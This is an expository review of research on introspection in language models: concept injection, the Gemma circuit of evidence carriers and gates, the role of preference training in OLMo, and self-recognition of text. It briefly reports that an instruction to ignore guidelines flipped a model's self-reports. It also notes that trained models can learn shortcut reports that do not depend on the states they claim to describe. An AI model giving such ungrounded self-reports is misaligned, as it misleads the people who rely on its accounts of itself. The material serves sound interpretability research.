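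Singh and colleagues' results suggest where such a detector might come from. Ordinary text is full of typos, abrupt changes of subject and out-of-place quotations, and registering them helps a model predict the next token. A mechanism that learned to flag odd text could also respond to odd activations by accident, which would explain why models confuse the two. This conjecture does not explain how the detector became connected to first-person sentences about an injected thought, or why the base models that Lindsey tested produced such sentences no more reliably with an injection than without one.

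## Why is the origin of the ability hard to explain and hard to test?

A language model's abilities usually have an obvious source in its training. Models write working code because their developers trained them on a great deal of code and later rewarded programs that ran. But training never included injected concepts, so the ability to detect them must have formed because of something else.

An explanation has to cover how information about an altered state reaches the point where the model answers, why the model uses that information, and how the model came to express it in words such as "I notice". The architecture accounts for the first, but the other two are much harder to explain.

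### What a transformer can reach

People sometimes argue that a language model can't know anything about its earlier processing, because only the chosen token survives from one step to the next. That is a mistake about transformers. At every layer and position, the network computes a key and a value from the residual stream and stores both in the key-value cache. When a later position reaches the same layer, it computes a query and compares it with the stored keys to decide how much weight each earlier position gets. One attention head at position j then outputs

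o(j) = Σ a(j,t) · v(t), summed over all positions t up to j

where v(t) is the value stored at position t and a(j,t) is its weight. An injection at position t changes the residual stream there, and so changes the keys and values that the layers above compute from it. Every later position can read the altered entries. The network needs no special organ for this, since it is how a transformer reads ordinary text.

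Information can also take indirect routes, rising a few layers, crossing to a later position and rising again. The number of routes that rise n layers and cross m positions is the binomial coefficient C(m+n, n), which is 184,756 for ten layers and ten positions. One of the prompts described in *latent introspection and other open source introspection* summarises a post by Janus, a writer known for describing language models as simulators of characters, on this flow of information.

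Information in the model moves only to higher layers and later positions. A result from layer 50 can therefore reach layer 10 at a later position only through the token the model wrote. After an injection two thirds of the way up, where Claude did best, only the last third of the layers can detect it and turn it into an answer.

Some information does persist after an injection. In the *Latent Introspection* experiment, the researchers stopped the steering before asking the question and could still recover up to 1.36 bits about which concept they had injected. Perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits. Rubin and colleagues could still measure a weak trace in untrained networks after 256 further tokens. Their probe picked the right one of nine sentences 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% when they had injected nothing.

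A network with random weights can't answer questions, so a trace a probe can find explains very little about a model's reports. Rubin and colleagues also gave the probe an advantage over the model by training it on labelled examples of injections. They caution that the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same features when it answers.

The number of tokens in a sentence is a more everyday example. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* argues that a model probably "knows" this number, because it is such a salient property of the input, yet models get it wrong when asked. A commenter doubted that they know it, because nothing in training obviously rewards an exact count. The commenter also pointed out that people have no introspective access to the hole in their own visual field. A system can contain a fact about itself, or even depend on it,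 without being able to report it.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at talking about inner states but little reason to examine its own. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* illustrates this with an imagined Reddit thread in which one user asks another what they see when they look inward. The reply begins "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", and the model has to predict what such a person would write next. The model's own activations are evidence of what the person would write only if they resemble what goes on in that person.

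A language model's processing might resemble human thought to some extent. If the resemblance were close enough, the easiest way for the model to imitate a person introspecting could be to introspect. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* allows for this but calls it very speculative, and adds that introspection would be less useful for predicting code or scientific papers.

During pretraining, the model's predictions also have no effect on its later input, because each next token comes from the training text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) conclude in *From Simulation to Enaction* that pretraining gives a model no incentive to recognise its own writing.

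It also gives the word "I" no fixed connection to the network. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) followed such language through the training of two families of small open models, including Pythia, whose training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. Of 42,500 continuations sampled from a Pythia model, only 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental.

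The other was OLMo 2, whose training text does include chatbot transcripts. The base model referred to an AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It produced 765 first-person statements by an AI, 74% of them when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. For every 100 continuations with a third-person reference, the base model produced about 6 with a first-person one, while the finished assistant produced 195. Post-training had moved the model from writing about a chatbot to speaking as one, but that change could happen without any access to internal states.

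Pretraining could still build skills that introspection requires. One is the sensitivity to odd text, which might also respond to odd activations. Lindsey suggests that another is representing what the people in a text are thinking, which helps a model predict the text. Either skill would have to transfer from other people's words to the model's own activations before the model could use it for self-report, and nobody has shown when or how this happens.

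Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a character to speak as, but it also teaches by imitation. When a training example contains a question about the assistant's inner workings, the model learns to give the answer somebody wrote and isn't rewarded for checking its own workings. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* raises the worry that a model capable of introspection might learn from such examples never to introspect when asked about itself.

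Šekrst counted how often one stock phrase of this kind, "as an AI language model", appears in training data. It never appeared in the collection used for Pythia. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the fine-tuning examples. Developers chose those examples, so their choices largely determined how the assistant described itself.

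Preference training rewards the answer a judge prefers. The judge can't see the activations, so a false but plausible self-report gets as much reward as a true one. According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a model does well at this stage by knowing what users like. A sense of its own uncertainty would help it avoid false claims, but the essay argues that this doesn't require anything as robust as introspection.

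The self-descriptions from this process can be unstable. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 replies were no. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. Šekrst also asked it to write a diary entry as itself, and 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and jogs in the park. These models have at most 1.4 billion weights and the questions concern consciousness, so the results are weak evidence about whether a large model can detect an injection. They do show that post-training can produce fluent first-person answers that depend more on the wording of the request than on any stable fact about the model.

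Reinforcement learning offers the most plausible incentive for introspection, because the model is graded on what it writes itself. If it can tell that it doesn't know the answer to a question, it can say so in its reasoning and avoid inventing one. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* describes this as the most likely origin of introspection, since checking whether it knows an answer might be more efficient for the model than memorising which questions it can answer.

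*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* replies that a model can usually get the same benefit by rereading its own text. It can recognize that a line of reasoning has made no progress in the same way whether the reasoning is its own or someone else's. The essay also expresses doubt that reinforcement learning could create a robust new capacity that the base model lacked. This doubt is weaker than it looks, because the base model may already have most of the components.

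Reasoning from incentives has been a poor guide to when these abilities appear. It points to reinforcement learning as the source, but in OLMo the reliable detection of injected concepts first appears after preference training. A model would also be expected to need practice on its own outputs before it responded measurably to its own writing, yet that response first appears after fine-tuning on text from elsewhere.

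Training also produces structures that nobody directly rewarded. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains an analogue of a global workspace, a shared store that many processes in the brain are thought to read from. They point out that neither the architecture nor the training explicitly promotes one. So the lack of an obvious reward for introspection is a reason to look for simpler explanations first, but it doesn't rule introspection out.

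### The candidate explanations

Researchers have suggested several ways in which the ability could have arisen. Each makes at least one prediction that the others don't share.

| Explanation | How the ability would arise | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training on its own outputs | A model that learns from text it wrote does better if it can recognise that text and the plans behind it. The same machinery then responds to an injected concept. | Practice on its own responses produces the ability, and equal practice on another model's responses does not. |
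| Preference training | Pushing a model towards one response and away from another teaches it to separate cases that imitation would blur. It doesn't matter who wrote the responses. | Pairs written by other models are enough, but imitating the preferred responses is not. |
| A general representation of its own state | The model keeps one record of what it is processing, because many tasks draw on it. Questions about its state read from that record. | Damage to one component impairs many kinds of self-report at once. |
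| Narrow circuits built for other jobs | Predicting text and holding conversations reward many small checks, such as one for unlikely words. An injection happens to set one off. | Damage to a check impairs one kind of self-report, along with the ordinary task the check serves. |
| Side effects of fine-tuning | Training that changes how a model behaves also changes how it describes itself. The description comes from the weights, without any reading of current activations. | The description survives when researchers cancel the behaviour. |
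| No introspection to explain | An injection makes "yes" or the concept word more likely. Imitated human talk about inner life supplies the rest of the sentence. | Injections shift answers to unrelated questions as much as answers about the model's state. |

Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, preference training may have built narrow circuits, since the first explanation is about when the ability arises and the second is about what arises. Different self-reports may also have different origins. Side effects of fine-tuning could explain how a model describes its habits, but they don't explain well how it detects a vector that a researcher has just added.

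An experiment with Qwen3-8B in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how such a side effect can look like self-knowledge. The researchers trained the model to start its answers to 500 ordinary questions with randomly assigned words. They then asked it questions that were not in the training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and found that it had learned to give the assigned words. They interpret this as an association between the question and the word that carries over to questions about the answer, which wouldn't require the model to examine any current state. The test also limited the model's choices to the 50 assigned words, which made the association easier to express.

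An explanation that works for one kind of self-report may not extend to another. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical in which developers occasionally copy the residual stream from one position to the next and train a model to count the copies. The model would probably become good at counting them, but there is no clear reason it would then detect anything else about itself. Likewise, a model rewarded for noticing uncertainty might still be unable to notice an injected concept.

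### Why nobody has tested them against each other

The most direct test would be to train a model twice, leaving out one suspected ingredient the second time, and then run the injection experiment on both versions. The ingredient might be preference pairs, text written by chatbots, or practice on the model's own outputs. Nobody appears to have published a full training run of this kind. The closest work is a set of small preference-training experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which start from a finished OLMo checkpoint and vary the last stage of training, using 5,000 pairs of responses. They hold pretraining fixed, so they can't show what pretraining contributed. The researchers also say they did not identify what causes the change during post-training.

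The origin of the ability is hard to test partly because pretraining is expensive. The clearest results come from models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, and most research groups can't afford to repeat the pretraining of even one. A small model is cheaper to train but might lack the ability with or without the training ingredient being tested.

The companies that could afford the experiment keep their training private, and their released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to replace it. Lindsey lists this as a limitation of the Claude comparisons. The closest thing to a control was a set of unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share a pretrained model with the public versions but had different post-training, meant to minimise refusals. Some of these variants often reported injections that hadn't happened, whereas the public models almost never did.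 Post-training clearly affects the answers, but the two pipelines differ in several ways, including their emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes the same gap for claims about consciousness. Frontier models learn in training to deny being conscious, and researchers have no otherwise identical models without that training to compare them with.

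Open models help only in part, because most developers release a base model and a finished assistant without the stages in between. Researchers therefore rely on OLMo's public checkpoints and training data, so much of the evidence about origins comes from one family of models and one order of training. Šekrst did not extend the trace to Qwen or Llama because each family has its own training pipeline and would need a separate study.

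Researchers can watch the behaviour appear in one model and inspect the mechanism in another, but they haven't watched the mechanism form step by step. The stage-by-stage comparison comes from OLMo, while the detailed circuit comes from Gemma3-27B. To find the components that detect an injection, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used transcoders, which re-express the computation in part of a layer as a large number of simpler features, many of which people can interpret. Good transcoders take a lot of computing power to train and developers seldom release them, but Gemma 3 has a public set, which is why the detailed circuit comes from that model.

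Even if researchers had every training checkpoint, they could misjudge when the ability arose if they tested only the model's answers. *Latent Introspection* found that detection can be too weak to appear in a model's sampled replies and still be visible in its middle layers. If a later stage of training only makes the model report what it could already detect, the ability will seem to have arisen at that stage.

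Newer training collections also contain more writing by and about chatbots, including research on introspection. For a model trained after Lindsey's paper came out, the data may include the injection prompt and examples of Claude's answers. These could teach the model the right phrases, but not which trials contain an injection. The effect of such text is still uncertain. Šekrst expected first-person AI language to become steadily more common as OLMo 2 trained on its four trillion tokens, but it appeared early in pretraining and then levelled off.

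Training a model to introspect doesn't necessarily avoid these obstacles, because the model can learn to give correct answers without introspecting. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to report simple internal signals. Straightforward supervised fine-tuning led to causal bypassing, in which a model's reports don't depend on the signal they are supposed to describe. The models did better, especially on unfamiliar data, when the researchers altered the signal during training and rewarded reports of the altered value. Researchers who add a suspected ingredient to training and then count correct reports could therefore conclude that it created introspection when it had only taught a shortcut.

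Concept injection can also put a network's activations into a state that no text would produce, and the network's response to that state may not have served any purpose in training. Lindsey acknowledges that the method may misrepresent what models can do in more natural settings. Researchers could work out how a model came to detect injected vectors and still not know how it came to report its ordinary uncertainty, or whether it can report its ordinary thoughts.

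## Which stage of training builds the circuit that detects injected thoughts?

The fullest study of this question is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (ICML 2026). It traces how one fully trained model, Gemma3-27B, detects an injection, then tests for the same behaviour at each training stage of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. It concludes that preference training is the stage that matters. The evidence is good for OLMo, but it is less clear what preference training adds. It might build a detector that the network lacked, or a firm habit of answering "no" that a signal already in the network can overcome.

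### What Gemma detects and what it misses

The researchers made steering vectors for 500 concepts and injected each one at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers, at strength 4, usually in 100 trials per concept. Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of trials, but the rate varied widely between concepts. It reported the injection at least 90% of the time for 55 concepts and never for 63. The rate was high for garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, and zero for irony, karma, pillows and silk. Lindsey had found nearly the opposite in Claude, which did best with abstract nouns, so the two models' detectors seem to be sensitive to different concepts.

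Gemma made no false reports under the standard prompt, but this result depends on the prompt's details. It comes from trials numbered 1 to 10, and the words "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples. The false positive rate also rose when the prompt described injected thoughts as "on the tip of your tongue" or didn't mention injection at all. It rose too when Gemma was asked to write a scene about an AI, or to continue a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob. Using a plain-text transcript without Gemma's usual chat formatting did not raise it. This helps when comparing training stages, because researchers have to test base models in plain text.

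### Evidence carriers and gates

Each transformer layer contains attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In the layers above the injection, the researchers replaced one component's output at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. They also copied outputs from runs with an injection into runs without one, and only copying the layer-45 MLP's output significantly raised the rate of reported injections. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

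To see what the MLPs compute, the researchers used transcoders to break the computation into simpler features. They ranked these features by how strongly each pushes the answer towards "no" and took the top 200 as candidate gates. In ordinary text, many of these candidates become active around negative answers. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, responds to phrases such as "oh no", "say no" and "a resounding NO". This gate is most active when the user asks about an injected thought and there isn't one, and it supports the default answer "no".

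Injecting a vector reduces the gates' activity. Researchers can also subtract the vector, which counts as a negative strength. The top gate is most active at zero strength and less active in both directions, so a plot of its activity against strength forms an inverted V.

One transcoder feature can't produce that shape by itself. Its output stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in proportion to its input, so as an injection goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the feature can only rise or only fall. Earlier features have to respond to the two sides separately. The researchers found features that do this and named them evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in its preferred direction, and each suppresses the gates. With one carrier for each side, a simplified gate would follow

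g(s) = max(0, g₀ − w · max(0, s) − w · max(0, −s)) = max(0, g₀ − w · |s|)

where s is the injection strength, g₀ the gate's activity at rest and w how strongly the carriers suppress it. If g₀ is 5 and w is 1, the gate's activity is 5 without an injection, 3 at a strength of 2 or −2, and 1 at a strength of 4 or −4.

The real network has hundreds of thousands of carriers. Some are specific to a subject. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to the "granite" vector, and one for astronomy responds to "constellations". Others respond to many different concepts, and in ordinary text they respond to interjections and informal changes of subject. Carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

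In the main causal test, the researchers "ablated" the top-ranked gates during injected trials by resetting them to their values without an injection, which turned them back on rather than off. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, Gemma reported an injection on up to 25.1% of trials.

The carriers passed similar tests, but each has a much smaller effect. Resetting about 441,000 of them reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. For six concepts examined closely, resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. The injected vector therefore increases the carriers' activity, which reduces the gates' activity and weakens the default "no".

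The gate result partly reflects how the researchers chose the gates. They picked features that push towards "no", so turning those features back on was bound to produce more "no" answers. A matching test on the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" is more informative. Resetting them hardly changed detection, and copying them into untouched runs produced very few detections. Gemma seems to report an injection almost entirely because something removes a "no", with little contribution from features that add a "yes".

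Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match what the network computes. The gate heads they found are different components, 32 attention heads in each of three smaller models (2.8% to 4.2% of the total). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single head that mattered. The difference may come from the tasks. Zou and colleagues altered one token early in the prompt, so attention had to carry the information to the point where the model answers. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues through the reply, so the vector is already present at that point. Zou and colleagues also chose their heads as a group, which can reveal heads that have little effect individually.

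### More than one direction

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes Gemma say "yes". To test this, the researchers divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gives a single direction in activation space. If detection depended only on this direction, an easily detected concept should become hard to detect when its value along the direction is replaced with that of a poorly detected concept.

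The swap had only part of this effect. It reduced detection of the easy concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that value and swapping everything else about the vector reduced detection nearly as much, to 44.4%. For the hard concepts, the first swap raised detection from 8.8% to 34.2%, and the second raised it to 32.8%.

The researchers also took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. These vectors point in opposite directions, so if detection depended on a single direction, at most one of them could trigger a report. Both triggered reports in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easy concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of hard ones. The inverted V would produce this result, since it falls on both sides of zero.

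This evidence rules out an explanation based on one "yes" direction. It is weaker against the idea that any large enough disturbance pushes the model towards "yes", because disturbances in both directions could have that effect. Two other results bear on that idea. Longer concept vectors were not easier to detect (the correlation was −0.15). Gemma also made no false reports, and still detected injections at moderate rates, under two other prompts: one let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the other rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The result under the second prompt is better evidence against the playwright objection, because that prompt gives the model a reason to avoid mentioning a concept.

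### Naming the concept is a later step

Detection worked best when the researchers injected the vector in the middle layers. When a prefill made Gemma say it had detected a thought, Gemma named the concept correctly more often as the injection moved towards the late layers, where the vector is close to the output.

The gates matter less for naming the concept than for detecting it. Turning them back on removed about three quarters of detections but reduced correct naming after the prefill only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the carriers reduced naming further, to 38.3%, so the carriers hold some information about which concept is present. Lederman and Mahowald separated detection from naming by studying models' replies, and the circuit supports that separation. Many carriers are specific to a subject, however, so the circuit doesn't support the idea of a detector completely blind to content.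 Most of the subject-specific detail seems to be lost where the carriers converge on a few gates.

### An anomaly detector made from ordinary features

According to the anomaly-detection hypothesis, the network has a general way of detecting unusual activations, and an injection triggers it. The circuit shows how this could work. The researchers suggest that each carrier covers one direction and that together they cover the space of possible anomalies. None of these features needs to have developed for self-report, because tracking geology, interjections or an upcoming "no" is useful for predicting text.

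Some evidence suggests that Gemma computes something like novelty between layers 37 and 45. When the researchers steered it along the direction that separates easy from hard concepts at layer 37, its replies sounded more assertive but no more surprised. When they recomputed the direction from activations at layer 45, steering along it also made the replies sound more surprised.

Size alone probably doesn't make an activation anomalous. Zou and colleagues found that localization accuracy was below chance when they injected random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors. Fornasiere and colleagues did get models to locate meaningless noise, but they disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, which gives the network much more to detect.

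It is less clear that the circuit compares activations with their context. A feature for geological terms would presumably also become active if the user had just mentioned granite, and nothing in the published account shows that the gates respond differently in that case. If they don't, an odd prompt could lower the gates' activation just as an injection does. That would explain why the models that Singh and colleagues tested often mistook an obsession written into the prompt for an injection. Measuring the gates' activation under such a prompt would test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

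The circuit shows that Gemma's report depends on its internal state in a fairly complicated way. It doesn't show that the report meets the second-order condition, because carriers and gates could do everything found so far without representing the state as a state of the system. Singh and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as only a first step towards the mechanistic evidence they want.

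### From base model to assistant

At injection strengths up to 4, the Gemma base model's answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. It reported an injection on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials, a rate comparable to the finished model's, but also on 42.3% of trials without one. The finished model made no false reports in plain text, so plain-text formatting doesn't explain the base model's false reports.

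The public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B cover more of the training stages. The base model had a high false positive rate. So did the model after supervised fine-tuning, which reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. After DPO, the false positive rate fell to about zero, and the model still reported a moderate share of real injections. This pattern held after the later reinforcement learning stage.

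These checkpoints differ in training data as well as training method, so the researchers ran their own small training experiments. Most started from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and used the same 5,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) for one pass through the pairs in batches of eight, or about 625 updates.

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. For a prompt with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the loss is

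loss = −log σ( β · [ (log π(y₊) − log π_ref(y₊)) − (log π(y₋) − log π_ref(y₋)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Making both responses more likely by the same amount wouldn't reduce the loss at all. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this feature, because it rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely and ignores the rejected one.

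| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) | Detects and names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another contrastive loss, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| OLMo's official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 | 2.4% |
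| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| OLMo's official supervised fine-tuning checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The model trained with standard DPO scored +14.4, which means that in 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, it would report an injection about 14 more times in the injected trials. It would also name the right concept in about 7 of the injected trials. The starting checkpoint scored −11.5, so training raised the score by 25.9 points.

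That gain could come from more correct reports, fewer false ones, or both. Suppose the starting model reported an injection on 28.5% of trials with an injection and 40% of trials without one, and the trained model did so on 14.4% and 0%. These rates are invented, but they give the same two scores. The model would have gained 25.9 points while detecting about half as many injections.

The comparisons show that DPO's effect depends on the contrast between paired responses and on the direction of that contrast. Shuffling the labels in the pairs left a score indistinguishable from zero, and reversing them produced the worst result of all. The reference model and the exact form of the loss aren't essential. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't help supervised fine-tuning, so staying close to that model doesn't explain DPO's effect.

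The content of the pairs matters much less. The researchers sorted the data into eight domains, such as code, mathematics and safety. Leaving out any one domain still gave scores between +8.3 and +14.2, and using only one gave scores between +3.8 and +14.9. Of the single domains, multilingual data scored highest and safety data lowest. The safety score was barely distinguishable from zero, although one would expect safety data to contain examples of an assistant denying that it has thoughts.

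### A new detector or a dependable "no"?

According to the preference-training hypothesis, a model becomes able to report injections by learning to favour one response over another. This could mean that preference training builds the detector. It could also mean that pretraining already supplies a signal that something is unusual, and preference training teaches the model to deny injections by default, reliably enough for the signal's effect to be visible in its answers. A base model that says "yes" 42% of the time when nothing has been injected may have such a signal, but its answers would hardly reveal it.

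After comparing the gates, the researchers conclude that post-training developed the gating mechanism and did not just bring out one that already existed. The top gate shows a clear inverted V in the finished Gemma but a much weaker one in the base model, where no single component has a noticeable effect on detection.

The gates' weakness in the base model fits the second reading at least as well, because the gates support "no" and are where we would expect a change if post-training strengthened the default denial. The two readings differ mainly on the carriers, which sense the injection, but the comparison of training stages tracks the gates. The comparison also has two technical weaknesses. The researchers applied transcoders trained on the finished model to the base model, and these may describe the base model's computation less well. They also searched for an important component in a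 model whose answers didn't distinguish injected trials from untouched ones, so there was little difference for any component to explain.

Fornasiere and colleagues came closest to testing this directly by repeating their yes-or-no question about dropout and noise at each of OLMo's training stages. The base model answered at chance, although it could tell almost perfectly which of two sentences had been disturbed. After supervised fine-tuning, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. After DPO, it said "yes" less often at every strength. It also said "yes" less often to questions without a correct answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads before the conversation, but not to questions whose answer was plainly yes.

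Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that, in terms of signal detection theory, DPO raised OLMo's criterion without lowering its sensitivity. Sensitivity is how well a system's internal evidence separates two cases, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before saying "yes". In a standard version of the theory, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 and a lenient criterion might catch 84% of real cases and raise false alarms on 50% of the others. With the same sensitivity and a strict criterion, it might catch 9% and raise false alarms on 1%. For these disturbances, then, preference training made the model less likely to say "yes" on weak evidence, but did not create the detector.

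This result also explains why the domain of the data made so little difference, since preference pairs on almost any subject could teach a general caution about unsupported claims. Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether safety training teaches models to deny having inner states. The drop in "yes" answers about the coin is evidence against that idea, as is the weak result from safety data alone in the concept-injection experiments. However, nobody has shown that the preferred responses in OLMo's data are more cautious than the rejected ones.

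The two studies' results conflict on supervised fine-tuning. Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo's answers already followed the disturbance at that stage, but in the concept-injection experiments the same stage scored −11.5. A stricter criterion can't account for the change that followed, because in the theory's standard version it shrinks the gap between correct reports and false alarms but can't turn a negative gap positive.

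Grading may explain part of the difference. In the concept-injection experiments, another model graded OLMo's free-form replies and counted incoherent ones as failures to detect. If a model answers "yes" half the time with or without an injection, and the injection garbles one reply in five, its detection rate falls to 40% while its false positive rate stays at 50%, giving a score of −10. A loss of that size could mask a small real sensitivity to injections. Once DPO has removed nearly all the false "yes" answers, garbled replies can no longer push the score far below zero. Fornasiere and colleagues avoided the problem by reading a single answer token. They also used noise instead of concepts and adjusted its strength for each training stage, so grading may not explain the whole difference.

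The last column of the table also fits the second reading. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, OLMo detected and named the concept on 4.6% of injected trials, compared with 3.5% for the official DPO checkpoint. Some of the 4.6% must be luck, since a model that often says "yes" for no reason will sometimes then name the concept because the vector makes that word more likely. But if DPO had built a much better detector, one would expect it to produce clearly more correct reports than supervised fine-tuning, and it produced fewer.

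The signal therefore probably comes mostly from pretraining, and the default "no" mostly from preference training. That default is only useful for detection if an injection can turn it off, so the carriers have to be connected to the gates. Post-training may have built or strengthened that connection, and the weak inverted V in the base model is some evidence that it did. Other habits from post-training further reduce reports. Suppressing Gemma's refusal behaviour makes it report many more injections, with a modest rise in false reports. A small trained addition to the network also raises detection, which suggests that the model's default answers understate what the circuit can detect.

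### How far other results confirm it

The researchers tried to reproduce the effect in a second model family by applying DPO to the Gemma base model. Their best run scored +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. The setting β = 0.1, which had worked best for OLMo, gave −4.9 on Gemma. Raising β to 0.5 reduced OLMo's own score to −0.3. Google's training evidently included data or stages that the researchers couldn't reproduce. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* acknowledges that whatever produces most of Gemma's ability is still unidentified.

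No published study appears to have repeated the stage-by-stage test with injected concepts on another family of models. Fornasiere and colleagues did the closest later work, but they used OLMo again and studied a different question. They measured localization throughout OLMo's pretraining and found that accuracy stayed near chance for most of that stage, then rose in the last checkpoints. The model could answer simple questions about the same sentences well before that, so the rise wasn't just a result of learning how to answer a two-way question.

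The signal itself appears much sooner. A probe trained by Rubin and colleagues could read it after 8.4 billion tokens. They also found that the released base model could often locate disturbances with no conceptual meaning. With injection at layer 6, the model correctly located random vectors on 32.6% of trials and concept vectors on 42.8%, where chance is about 11%. They caution that none of this directly tests when the yes-or-no ability appears. The results do show that a model can learn to answer some questions about its altered activations before preference training.

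Repeating the full comparison on small models would take less compute but probably wouldn't show which stage builds the circuit. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) confirmed that a general shift towards "yes" dominates small models' answers to the yes-or-no question. A change between training stages would therefore reflect how readily the model says "yes" rather than whether it detects injected thoughts.

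Post-training isn't enough for a model to report what its activations contain, either. In the tests by Ferrara, the post-trained assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was among the models that did no better than guessing, although probes could still read the signal at the last layer before the answer. Whatever connects such a signal to an answer in Gemma was missing or too weak in Qwen.

OLMo's preference pairs came from a fixed public dataset. The model therefore learned to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one, without practising on responses it generated during preference training. It had already shown a measurable response to its own writing one training stage earlier.

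## Does training on its own outputs teach a model to read itself?

Whatever a chatbot writes becomes part of its next input. In pretraining, a model only continues other people's text. In reinforcement learning, it writes whole replies, and training adjusts its weights based on how good they were. According to the own-outputs hypothesis, training on its own replies teaches a model to recognize which text is its own and what it had meant to say, and the same mechanisms later respond to an injected concept.

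Reading its own internal state might help a model write a long answer, such as a proof. Halfway through the proof, the model's key-value cache may contain intermediate results about the steps it was going to take. If the model wrote the first half, those results are a good guide to the second half. If someone else supplied the first half as a prefill, the stored plan may not match the text, and a model that detects the mismatch can drop the plan.

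Asvin G. and Lindsey contrast this with a common view of pretrained models as simulators, which can play any character in their training data and have no special tie to any of them. Post-training usually trains the model only on the assistant's turns, which are often selected for quality rather than probability. A model might therefore come to treat the assistant's words as its own actions. They call this a move from simulation to "enaction". They predict that such a model would recognise text it had generated (on-policy text), be more certain when continuing it than when continuing text from any other source (off-policy text), and settle on what to write before starting.

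### Asking models which text is theirs

Researchers first tested self-recognition by asking models to identify their own outputs, in work that Lindsey reviews. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning made them very good at it. Models that were better at recognizing their own answers also preferred them more strongly. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose the answer they rated best. Laine and colleagues found that only some models performed clearly above chance.

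Much of this disagreement probably comes from the tests. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) compared between 13 and 21 models and found that accuracy depended on the type of task, on whether a model judged one text or a pair, and on whether the text appeared in the user's turn or the assistant's. It also confirmed that models tend to identify whichever text they judge better as their own. A model that does this will seem to recognise its own text if it writes well and seem unable to if it writes poorly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models asked to name the author of a text mostly guessed GPT or Claude, and that their reasoning often associated those families with high-quality writing.

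Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested whether models detect their own text better than text from other models of the same generation. In general they did not, though four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, did significantly better on their own text.

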